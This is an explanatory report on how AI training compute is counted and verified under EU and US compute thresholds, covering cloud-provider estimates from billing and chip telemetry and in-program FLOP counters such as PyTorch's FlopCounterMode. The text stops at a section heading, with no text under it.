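# Verifying AI training compute: measurement by the cloud provider and counters inside the training process

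## What must developers report, and where can compute be measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have set compute thresholds above which a model's developer must follow extra rules on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Most of these rules don't apply to models below the threshold. Developers normally calculate their own training compute. Others can check the figure if whoever runs the machines measures the work from outside, or if software inserted into the training program counts the operations.

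*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house research service, gives the usual reasons for regulating by compute. Compute correlates with what a model can do. It also rises with cost, so it picks out the best-funded companies. A company can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. The study also concedes that the link with capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain some of their ability from extra computation while answering.

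The developer designs and trains the model. The provider operates the data centre and rents out its chips, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. Some developers own their machines and are their own providers. The regulator is the public body that enforces the rules. In EU texts, "provider" instead means the company that places a model on the market, which is usually the developer.

### Operations, speed and utilisation

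A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point format, which computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is the speed of a chip or cluster of chips.

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has an advertised peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 50% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Ten thousand of them would need a little over 23 days.

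Two people can honestly count the compute used in the same training run and get totals that differ by a third. Training sends text forward through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and then works backwards to find how each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) should change. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the forward pass takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes roughly 4. The total of roughly 6 is called model FLOP, meaning the operations that the mathematics requires, each counted once.

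The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore often discard some and calculate them again later, which is called recomputation. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token (hardware FLOP), a third more than the 6 that the mathematics requires (model FLOP). Partial recomputation leaves a smaller gap. A utilisation figure can use either count, divided by the number of FLOP the chips could perform at peak speed.

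### What the European Union counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The Act only briefly covers which operations count toward the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

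Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. Since they plan and allocate chips well ahead, they should estimate the compute before the main training run begins. In the notice, they give the figure to two significant digits (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describe how they calculated it. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking compute, because any fine-tuning it does (further training that adapts the model after the main run) counts toward the same total. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

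As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then draw the boundary with examples:

| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
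| Training other models whose parameters go into this one, by merging or as a starting point | Training a parent model from which this one learns by imitation (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training |
| | Evaluations and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| | Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards |

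Under the rule on synthetic data, if a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. On a plain reading, a developer distilling a model must also count the compute the parent model uses to produce private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent.

The European total excludes recomputation, so it is in effect a count of model FLOP. It also adds up several activities, which makes it hard to check. A meter counts operations, but most lines in the table depend on what the operations were for. For example, an evaluation that runs between two training steps on the same chips is excluded. Generating synthetic data counts, even if it was done months earlier on a different cluster, in a job that consists only of forward passes and so resembles ordinary use of a finished model.

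Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers could verify usage without access to proprietary information. That seems right for the total on a customer's account, but much less so for the part that counts under the law, because someone, most obviously the developer, has to tell the provider what each job was for.

### Two accepted methods and a 30% margin

Developers may estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission describes two methods.

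The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results. In one worked example, the documentation for an image generator with a billion parameters lists 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the training compute is about 10^23 FLOP.

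The 50% utilisation is an assumption. At 35%, the same chip-hours would give about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The difference could matter because the guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as the sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. The guidelines also don't specify which measure of utilisation to use. A developer who uses one based on hardware FLOP will count recomputation, which the total is allowed to leave out.

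The architecture-based method starts from the model. The developer multiplies the number of passes in training by the number of operations in each full pass, forward and backward. For large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of the 2 and the 4 above. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The method requires no record of chips or hours, but it does require the parameter and token counts, which developers of leading systems often keep secret.

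Many recent large models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so using the full parameter count in the formula would overstate their compute several times over. The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the input. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the input length in tokens, a test that practically every language model passes. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite for the formula applies the one-twelfth test to the width of the model's internal layers, a much smaller number. Models with very long inputs can fail that test, and the formula then understates their compute.

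Whichever method the developer picks, every operation counts equally, regardless of numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so under the hardware formula, an hour of 8-bit training counts for about twice as much as an hour of 16-bit training at the same utilisation. An outsider who knows the chips and the hours but not the number format can misestimate the run's compute by a factor of two.

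A 30% margin is wide for a sharp threshold. A developer who estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold and owes no notification, yet the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 with the estimate still within its margin. The Commission's stated reason for the margin is that precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete. That is reasonable, but a regulator who measured 1.1 × 10^25 would have trouble showing that the developer had been anything worse than imprecise. A discrepancy of more than 30% can also arise when nobody has done anything wrong. In a run with full recomputation, a meter that counts hardware FLOP will read a third above a correct count of model FLOP.

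### How the Commission checks

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require changes. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. As the guidelines describe them, none of these powers amounts to measuring a training run.

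The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and that the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Neither set was about training compute, but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the EU, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. The compute threshold is the most concrete of those criteria.

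The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main changes as later dates for high-risk systems, some new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. None of these changes the 10^25 threshold. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

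### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, counting both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The statute does not mention recomputation or the generation of synthetic data. A developer close to the threshold could presumably argue for including or excluding them, and counting full recomputation would raise the total by a third.

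SB 53 does not require anyone to report a compute figure. A developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These duties depend on the compute total, but the developer calculates it privately, and others would probably learn of it only in a dispute or through a whistleblower.

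New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Amendments after its passage brought it close to California's law, including in how it treats later training, and gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Much as in California, large developers report on safety and incidents, but the state has no compute measurement of its own to check a developer's judgment of whether it is above the threshold.

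The United States came closest to requiring a real compute report with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to inform the Department of Commerce about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning, synthetic data or recomputation counted toward the total, and it left Commerce to refine the technical conditions.

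The order also required anyone with a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its peak, would reach 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days, so Commerce would have had a list of the places where a reportable run could be completed within weeks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

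### Rules that would make the provider report

All of these training thresholds put the duty on the developer. A thinner body of rules and proposals addresses the company with the machines.

The 2023 order also told Commerce to draft reporting rules for cloud companies, and Commerce published a proposal in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction with them that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. They would have reported the customer and the training run, but not a metered total of the compute used. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks come from an earlier order, issued in January 2021.

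The other route is export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses advanced chip exports for the Commerce Department, already requires a class of approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These records cover chips but do not give FLOP. American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). BIS can attach cloud restrictions to a chip export licence, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give it explicit power over remote access.

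Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to verify any such restrictions. The provider would gather its records of which customer had which chips, its bills and any readings of activity or power draw. From these it would calculate a FLOP total for each customer, much as in the Commission's hardware-based method. It would check each total against the hours it had billed and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only heavy users in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

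Two researchers proposed this audit, and they rate it as new, relatively invasive, and of medium effectiveness, which in their scheme means that a sophisticated customer could evade it. The simplest way to evade it is to spread the work over several providers, so the researchers want providers to share information as banks do to fight fraud. The audit would also measure a different quantity from the one in the AI Act or SB 53. It would show how much compute a provider supplied to a customer over half a year, regardless of whether the customer used it to train one large model, train forty small ones, or answer questions from the public.

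### Where a meter can sit

A measurement of compute has to be taken somewhere, and whoever controls that place can alter the reading or withhold it.

Compute can be measured most directly inside the training program, where code has access to the parameter count, token count and number format. This code can tally model FLOP at each step and separate evaluations from training, which is nearly what the European guidelines call for. But the developer writes the program and decides which version runs, so even an exact count depends on trusting the developer.

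The host, one layer down, is the server software that controls the chips. It can record which programs ran, for how long, how much memory they used and how busy the chips were. The rental contract determines whether these records count as the developer's own report or the provider's. A customer who rents whole servers often gets full administrative rights over them and can then alter the records. Under a managed service, the provider keeps those rights.

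The provider's own management systems are another source of data, and customers normally can't access them. They include the scheduler that assigns chips to customers, the billing database, and small controllers on the server boards that send temperature and power readings to the operator over a separate network. The provider needs most of these records to run its business, so a regulator would not be asking it to start from nothing. The records contain very little about what the chips calculated, but they can show, for example, that a customer had 8,000 chips for six weeks, which is enough to work out the most computation those chips could have done.

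The sensors furthest from the training process are outside the machines, such as power meters on a rack or on the building's supply. They give the coarsest readings, since the same power draw can correspond to different numbers of operations. The provider usually owns these sensors too, but an electricity company may have its own readings for the building. This is also the easiest place for a regulator to have its own meter, because an inspector could install one without touching anyone's software.

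Measurements taken further from the training program depend less on the developer, but they also reveal less about the quantity that the laws define. The cloud provider is not neutral either, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is a very large order and some of the biggest cloud companies hold stakes in the developers they supply. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of the checks they propose rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips, since that party supplies the documents. When a developer owns its data centre, the company whose compute figure is being checked also owns the program, the host, the management systems and usually the power meters.

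## How does a cloud provider estimate a customer's compute?

A cloud provider can fill in most of the European Commission's hardware-based formula (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds) without asking the developer. It knows how many chips it rented out, of what kind and for how long, but doesn't automatically know their utilisation.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of dealing with the gap. The provider can apply an assumed typical utilisation to its allocation records, which gives a "theoretical compute budget", or use readings from the machines to work out how hard the chips ran, which gives an "empirical compute budget". The paper is a policy proposal based on a survey of what data centres can already do, and the researchers did not test either estimate on a real customer.

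### Estimating from allocation records

Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100 chips for 30 days. The provider has to look up the chip's peak speed, which is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA lists the fastest version, the SXM, at 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit formats common in training (1 TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s), and marks the figure with an asterisk. According to the footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), starred speeds assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Ordinary training rarely uses it, so the right peak is about 989 TFLOP/s, and a provider that used the listed figure would double its estimate of the customer's compute.

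The rest is multiplication:

8,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the compute ceiling, the most these chips could have done if all of them had run at full speed for the whole month. At the 30% to 50% utilisation assumed in most published examples, this customer would have used between 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies inside that range, and the customer would cross it at a utilisation of about 49%. A provider that has only allocation records therefore can't tell whether the customer crossed the threshold.

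The chip version and the number format matter at least as much. Another datasheet from NVIDIA gives the slower PCIe version of the H100 a 16-bit peak of about 756 TFLOP/s after halving. With 8-bit numbers, the SXM version reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s without any help from sparsity. For 8,000 chips over 30 days, the totals in FLOP are:

| Chip and number format | Ceiling | At 30% utilisation | At 50% utilisation |
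|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 16-bit | 2.05 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | 4.10 × 10^25 | 1.23 × 10^25 | 2.05 × 10^25 |
| H100 PCIe, 16-bit | 1.57 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |

The allocation record shows which version of the chip the provider rented out, but the customer's program determines the number format and may use more than one. According to NVIDIA's (2022) announcement of the H100, the chip's software can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of a model to the next, so a run may fall between the top two rows. A provider that wants an upper bound has to assume the fastest format the chip supports for training, which gives 4.10 × 10^25 FLOP for this customer.

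Heim and colleagues give an estimate that leaves out one of the factors, the chip's peak speed. In a footnote, they estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26. The total is 10^26 only if the peak is about 630 TFLOP/s, which is lower than any 16-bit figure in NVIDIA's H100 datasheets. Even the PCIe version would reach 1.2 × 10^26. The researchers may have used a discounted speed or made a mistake, but readers can't tell which without knowing the peak they used.

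*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) had put the requirement at 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilization. That implies a peak of about 1,000 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches NVIDIA's preliminary figure for the SXM version. The two papers' examples differ by almost a factor of two in chip-hours for the same total compute. Neither paper's argument depends on the exact number, but a provider reporting to a regulator should probably state the peak and the number format next to the total so that others can redo the calculation.

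Providers can run the calculation while the customer is still using the chips. Heim and Egan, writing about the American threshold of 10^26, suggest warnings when a customer's accumulated chip-hours reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. At the threshold, the provider would carry out identity checks and cut off a customer who hadn't completed them. With the European threshold and the 8,000 chips above, a provider counting against the 16-bit ceiling would give its warnings on days 8 and 12. If it assumed 40% utilisation instead, the warnings would come on days 19 and 30, and the customer would finish the month below the threshold, at 8.2 × 10^24. Using the ceiling gives earlier warnings but also flags some customers who never come close to the threshold.

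Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of compute use, in FLOP/s, alongside the total. A customer that leaves after a week has used little compute in total, but a rate of 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s shows that it had enough hardware for a very large run, which it could continue with another provider.

### What providers record and what customers can alter

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five categories and assess each for how widely providers collect it and whether a customer could falsify it:

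| Data | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address, payment card and IP address | Yes | Yes, a customer could fake much of it |
| Billing data, such as the hardware requested and hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings, such as power draw and network traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
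| Server readings, such as chip activity and memory traffic | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| The workload itself: code, data and training settings | No, and providers normally can't inspect it | Unclear |

The ratings for cluster and server readings assume that the readings are genuine and that the customer can disguise a workload only by changing what the chips do. A later section covers how well such disguises work. For server readings, the assumption fails if the customer administers the server.

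Billing data is the hardest to alter because the provider's own systems create it as they allocate chips, and the customer can't access those systems. The two companies also have opposing interests, since the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer will dispute hours it didn't get. Heim and Egan add that customers don't usually share AI chips, so in most cases nobody else could have used a chip during an hour billed to one customer.

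This protection works against cheating by the customer, but not by a provider with close ties to the developer, which Heim and colleagues think has an unusually strong incentive to collude. Customer details are also the easiest records to fake, so the link between a bill and a real company is less reliable than the bill itself. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider has published its procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, so an auditor would have to learn each system from the company that runs it.

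Customers can also be billed for time when their chips aren't training. Providers bill some servers on demand, in units from seconds to hours, and reserve others for days or months. A customer who reserves 8,000 chips for 30 days and spends the first five getting the software to run still pays for all 30. The ceiling on the customer's compute remains valid, but an estimate that applies a typical training utilisation to all 30 days will be 20% too high.

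The more basic problem is that a bill doesn't show how the customer divided the chips among its jobs. If the 8,000 chips trained two models in turn, with half the compute going to each, each model would use about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP even at 50% utilisation, well under the European threshold. Heim and Egan therefore treat total usage as a first filter, to identify the few customers large enough to examine more closely.

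A customer whose ceiling is below the threshold cannot have trained a model above it on those chips in that period. For 30 days of H100 use and the European threshold, this would rule out any customer with fewer than about 1,950 chips, assuming 8-bit numbers throughout. However, the ceiling covers only one provider and one period, and the customer may have begun or finished the run elsewhere. A ceiling above the threshold does not by itself prove that the customer trained such a model.

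Other routine records help a little in working out which chips trained the same model. The provider knows how it wired the servers together, and two groups of chips with no fast connection between them are less likely to have worked on the same model. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, which can suggest whether machines elsewhere took part. But to divide the total among individual runs, the provider needs either the customer's own account of its jobs or readings from the machines.

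### Measuring how hard the chips worked

AI chips contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as instructions executed or data moved. Engineers mostly use them to find out why a program is slow. On NVIDIA's chips, two software tools provide these and other readings. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) works through the driver, the software that lets a server use its chips, and reports each chip's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and utilisation. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings from many chips at once and adds more detailed ones, including how much data moves through memory and between chips, and the share of time the tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training.

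NVML's "utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, however little arithmetic that program did, so it differs from the utilisation in the compute formula. A chip that spends most of a second waiting for data can still show 100%. If a provider put an NVML reading of 95% for the 8,000 chips into the formula, it would get 1.95 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the ceiling.

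DCGM's figure for tensor-core activity is much closer to what the provider needs, but the provider must still correct it for clock speed, because chips slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit. If the tensor cores are active half the time and the chip runs at 80% of the clock speed behind its rated peak, it achieves roughly 40% of that peak. For the 8,000 chips, that is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider must also know the number format. Heim and colleagues regard counters that distinguish between formats as a direct measurement of the operations performed, but note that collecting such detail on an individual customer is unusual.

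Even a perfect reading of this kind gives hardware FLOP, which include recomputed operations. Suppose the measured utilisation is 50% and the total is 1.03 × 10^25. With full recomputation, the model FLOP are only 7.7 × 10^24, so the developer could correctly tell the Commission that it is below the threshold even though the hardware total is above it. The reading also includes any evaluations and abandoned experiments that ran on the same chips. Heim and colleagues therefore describe empirical measurements, too, as an upper bound on the compute used for any particular workload.

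Where activity counters aren't available, the provider can use less direct signals, such as memory traffic. By NVIDIA's figures, an H100 at its 16-bit peak performs about 295 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. Training reuses each number many times once it is on the chip, so it can keep the tensor cores busy with comparatively little memory traffic. A model answering a single user has to read all its parameters from memory for each token, and does only about one operation per byte. Two customers with identical memory traffic could therefore differ in compute by a factor of several hundred. The provider has to know roughly what kind of program is running before it can estimate FLOP from memory traffic.

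Network traffic is more useful for identifying which servers are working on the same job than for estimating how much computation they do. Large training runs spread one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly, so heavy traffic within a set of servers suggests that they share a job. Traffic also rises with the amount of computation, but the ratio depends on how the developer has divided up the model.

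A provider can easily measure a cluster's power draw, but it is hard to infer compute from it. An SXM chip draws up to 700 watts, so 8,000 of them can draw 5.6 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A provider can easily tell that from an idle cluster. But power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic, and moving data also takes power. Heim and colleagues think that calibration on a particular type of chip could improve the estimate. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and classes power monitoring on its own as ready only for coarse detection.

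The September 2026 proposal by Avellar and Grunewald roughly ranks these options. Providers would use measured utilisation where available. Otherwise, they would combine billed hours with a default utilisation or infer compute from power draw. The default would need some care, because the hypothetical customer is under the European threshold at 40% and over it at 50%. The proposed comparison with billed hours would reveal a job that the provider had left out of its sum, but not a wrong utilisation.

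### Who controls the host

NVML and DCGM both depend on the driver, so their readings count as the provider's own only if the provider administers the operating system where the driver runs. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest operator, because their designers meant them for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

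Customers who want full control and the best performance often rent "bare metal", meaning a physical server with none of the provider's software on it. Heim and colleagues say that chip activity, memory traffic and performance counters are difficult to collect under such contracts. The provider can still measure the servers' power use, and it can measure traffic between servers at its own network switches.

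A customer who rents a virtual machine gets a simulated computer, while the provider controls the hypervisor, the software layer that creates it. Heim and colleagues suggest taking measurements from the hypervisor, but in practice this depends on how the provider connects the chips. Providers commonly use "passthrough", in which the hypervisor hands a whole chip over to the virtual machine. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, where the customer is the administrator, and the provider's own copy of NVML can't reach the chip. The provider would have to ask the customer to run a monitoring program, and the customer would then control the reading. Some virtualisation products keep part of the driver on the provider's side, and NVML still works there. A regulator therefore needs to know where the driver ran, as well as whether the customer rented virtual machines.

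The provider can observe the most under a managed service, where the customer submits jobs and the provider administers the operating system. The provider can then run DCGM itself on every server and match the readings to individual jobs in its scheduler.

Confidential computing hides much of this information from the provider. It encrypts and isolates a customer's code and data while the chips are working on them, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. NVIDIA advertises the H100 as the first AI chip with this feature built in. In its full confidential mode, the H100 also turns off its performance counters, because patterns in them could leak information about the protected work. The provider can then see only billing records, power draw and the volume of network traffic. The ceiling for the 8,000 chips would stay the same, but the provider would again have to assume their utilisation.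 Heim and Egan expected this problem and recommended relying on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are connected, all of which the provider knows from the customer's order.

### What providers log today, and privacy

Little public evidence shows which readings providers keep. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read published privacy policies. They report that providers often already collect cluster and server readings to understand workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. But Heim and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about server readings. In their main table, they write that providers "potentially" collect them, but in an appendix they describe chip activity as already widely collected.

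Newer work hasn't settled the question. Ansari rates billing and allocation data as "currently deployable" for monitoring, but the rating relies heavily on Heim and colleagues' assessment, so it isn't independent confirmation. Avellar and Grunewald ask for utilisation and power readings only "where available". The lack of a recent survey hardly matters for billing data, since providers need that data to charge customers. For chip activity, it would help a regulator to ask each provider what it records, how often, and under which types of contract.

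The privacy objections also depend on what the provider measures. A provider that adds up chip-hours learns nothing new about its customer, though the total may still be commercially sensitive. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed activity readings, though only metadata, could expose something about a customer's data, and they want terms of service to spell out how providers collect, store and use them. They reject direct inspection of code or data as unacceptable, because providers promise not to look at customer data except when maintenance or the law requires it. Heim and Egan also argue that intrusive rules would provoke the industry and make American providers less attractive.

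Some big cloud providers also develop AI models that compete with their customers' models, so it is sensitive for them to hold detailed records of a rival's training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider keep most readings and report to the government only on reasonable suspicion of a violation. This limits what the government sees, but a competing provider would still have the readings. To calculate total compute, however, the provider needs only average utilisation, chip type and number format. It could keep daily averages for each customer and delete the second-by-second readings, which are the most likely to reveal how a model works. An auditor could then no longer check the averages against the original readings.

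## How do counters inside the training process work?

A training program can count its own operations, so nobody has to estimate how heavily the chips were used. Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and the sizes of two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) determine how many operations it takes to multiply them. A counter inside the program therefore needs only the sizes of the matrices in each multiplication to keep a running total of operations.

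PyTorch, the software library many AI developers use to write training programs, includes such a counter, called FlopCounterMode. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for large training runs, has a similar tool.

### Counting one multiplication

A PyTorch program doesn't instruct the chip directly. It requests an operation by name, such as "multiply these two matrices", and PyTorch routes the request to the code for whichever chip is in use. FlopCounterMode intercepts the request on the way. Debian's *flop_counter.py*, a public copy of the counter's source code from PyTorch 2.6, shows the steps:

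1. The counter looks up the operation in a list of formulas. The list has 17 entries, for matrix multiplication, attention (the part of a language model that relates each token to others) and convolution (an operation common in image models).
2. If the operation isn't on the list, the counter tries to break it into simpler operations and looks up each of those.
3. The operation runs on the chip as usual.
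4. The formula takes the sizes of the matrices, but not the numbers in them, and returns a number of FLOP.
5. The counter adds this number to a total for the whole program and to a subtotal for the part of the model that requested the operation.

Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns produces m × n results. Each result takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, which PyTorch rounds up to 2k, so the formula is 2 × m × k × n. For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096:

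2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 1.37 × 10^11 FLOP

The rounding adds about 17 million FLOP, or 0.01%. An H100 at its 16-bit peak would finish the job in about 0.14 milliseconds, but the FLOP count would be the same if the job took ten times as long or used 8-bit numbers.

### Where the 6 comes from

The same formula gives the rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Take one layer of a model, with its parameters in a matrix of k rows and n columns, and pass m tokens through it. Training then requires three multiplications:

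| Multiplication | Sizes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: token values by parameters | (m × k) by (k × n) | 2mkn |
| Backward pass: errors by parameters, to pass the errors to the previous layer | (m × n) by (n × k) | 2mkn |
| Backward pass: token values by errors, to find how each parameter should change | (k × m) by (m × n) | 2mkn |

The layer has k × n parameters, so the total of 6mkn is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. If m, k and n are all 4,096, training the layer on those tokens takes three times the figure above, or 4.12 × 10^11 FLOP. PyTorch's code for convolutions also counts the two backward calculations separately. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) likewise puts the backward pass at about twice the FLOP of the forward pass.

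For a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP

With full recomputation, the 6 becomes 8 and the chips perform 8.4 × 10^24 hardware FLOP.

The rule assumes the developer trains every parameter. In some kinds of fine-tuning, the developer freezes most of the model and trains a small addition to it. The program then skips the third multiplication for the frozen layers, and the figure falls to about 4. FlopCounterMode would handle this correctly without adjustment, because it counts only the multiplications the program requests.

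### Adding up steps and chips

A training run consists of many nearly identical steps, each of which processes a batch of tokens and then updates the parameters. If the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 16 million tokens per step, each step takes 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule, and the run needs 937,500 steps.

On a cluster of 8,000 chips, each chip normally runs its own copy of the program with its own counter, which would show about 8.4 × 10^14 FLOP per step. The developer adds up the 8,000 totals. This still works if several chips share one multiplication, since each counter then uses the size of its own chip's slice. The developer could also count on one chip and multiply by 8,000, but only if all the chips do equal work, and they often don't, for example when some hold more layers than others.

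FlopCounterMode isn't really meant to run for weeks. PyTorch's *torch.utils* (2023), a documentation page last updated in July 2026, recommends using it for a few representative steps if running time or memory matters. Realistically, then, a developer would count the operations in one step and multiply by the number of steps in the training log. The developer has to count again whenever the batch size, passage length or model changes.

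An accurate total depends on the log as much as on the counter. Large runs crash fairly often, and the developer restarts them from the last saved copy of the model, repeating some steps. If the developer multiplies the compute per step by the number of the final step, the total leaves out this repeated work. A counter that runs throughout training resets to zero each time the program switches it on, so the developer must save the earlier totals.

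### What the count adds to the provider's records

The customer in the previous section rented 8,000 H100s for 30 days. The provider could tell from the allocation records only that the customer's compute was between 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold. If the customer used the chips for the 70-billion-parameter run, an accurate count inside the program would give 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP, well below the threshold. The count would be the same whether the chips ran at 31% utilisation all month or at 40% for 23 days and then sat idle.

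The count also covers a single training run, unlike a bill. If the customer trained two models in the same month, each program would have its own total, and the developer could switch the counter off during evaluations to leave them out of the total.

### Where an honest count goes wrong

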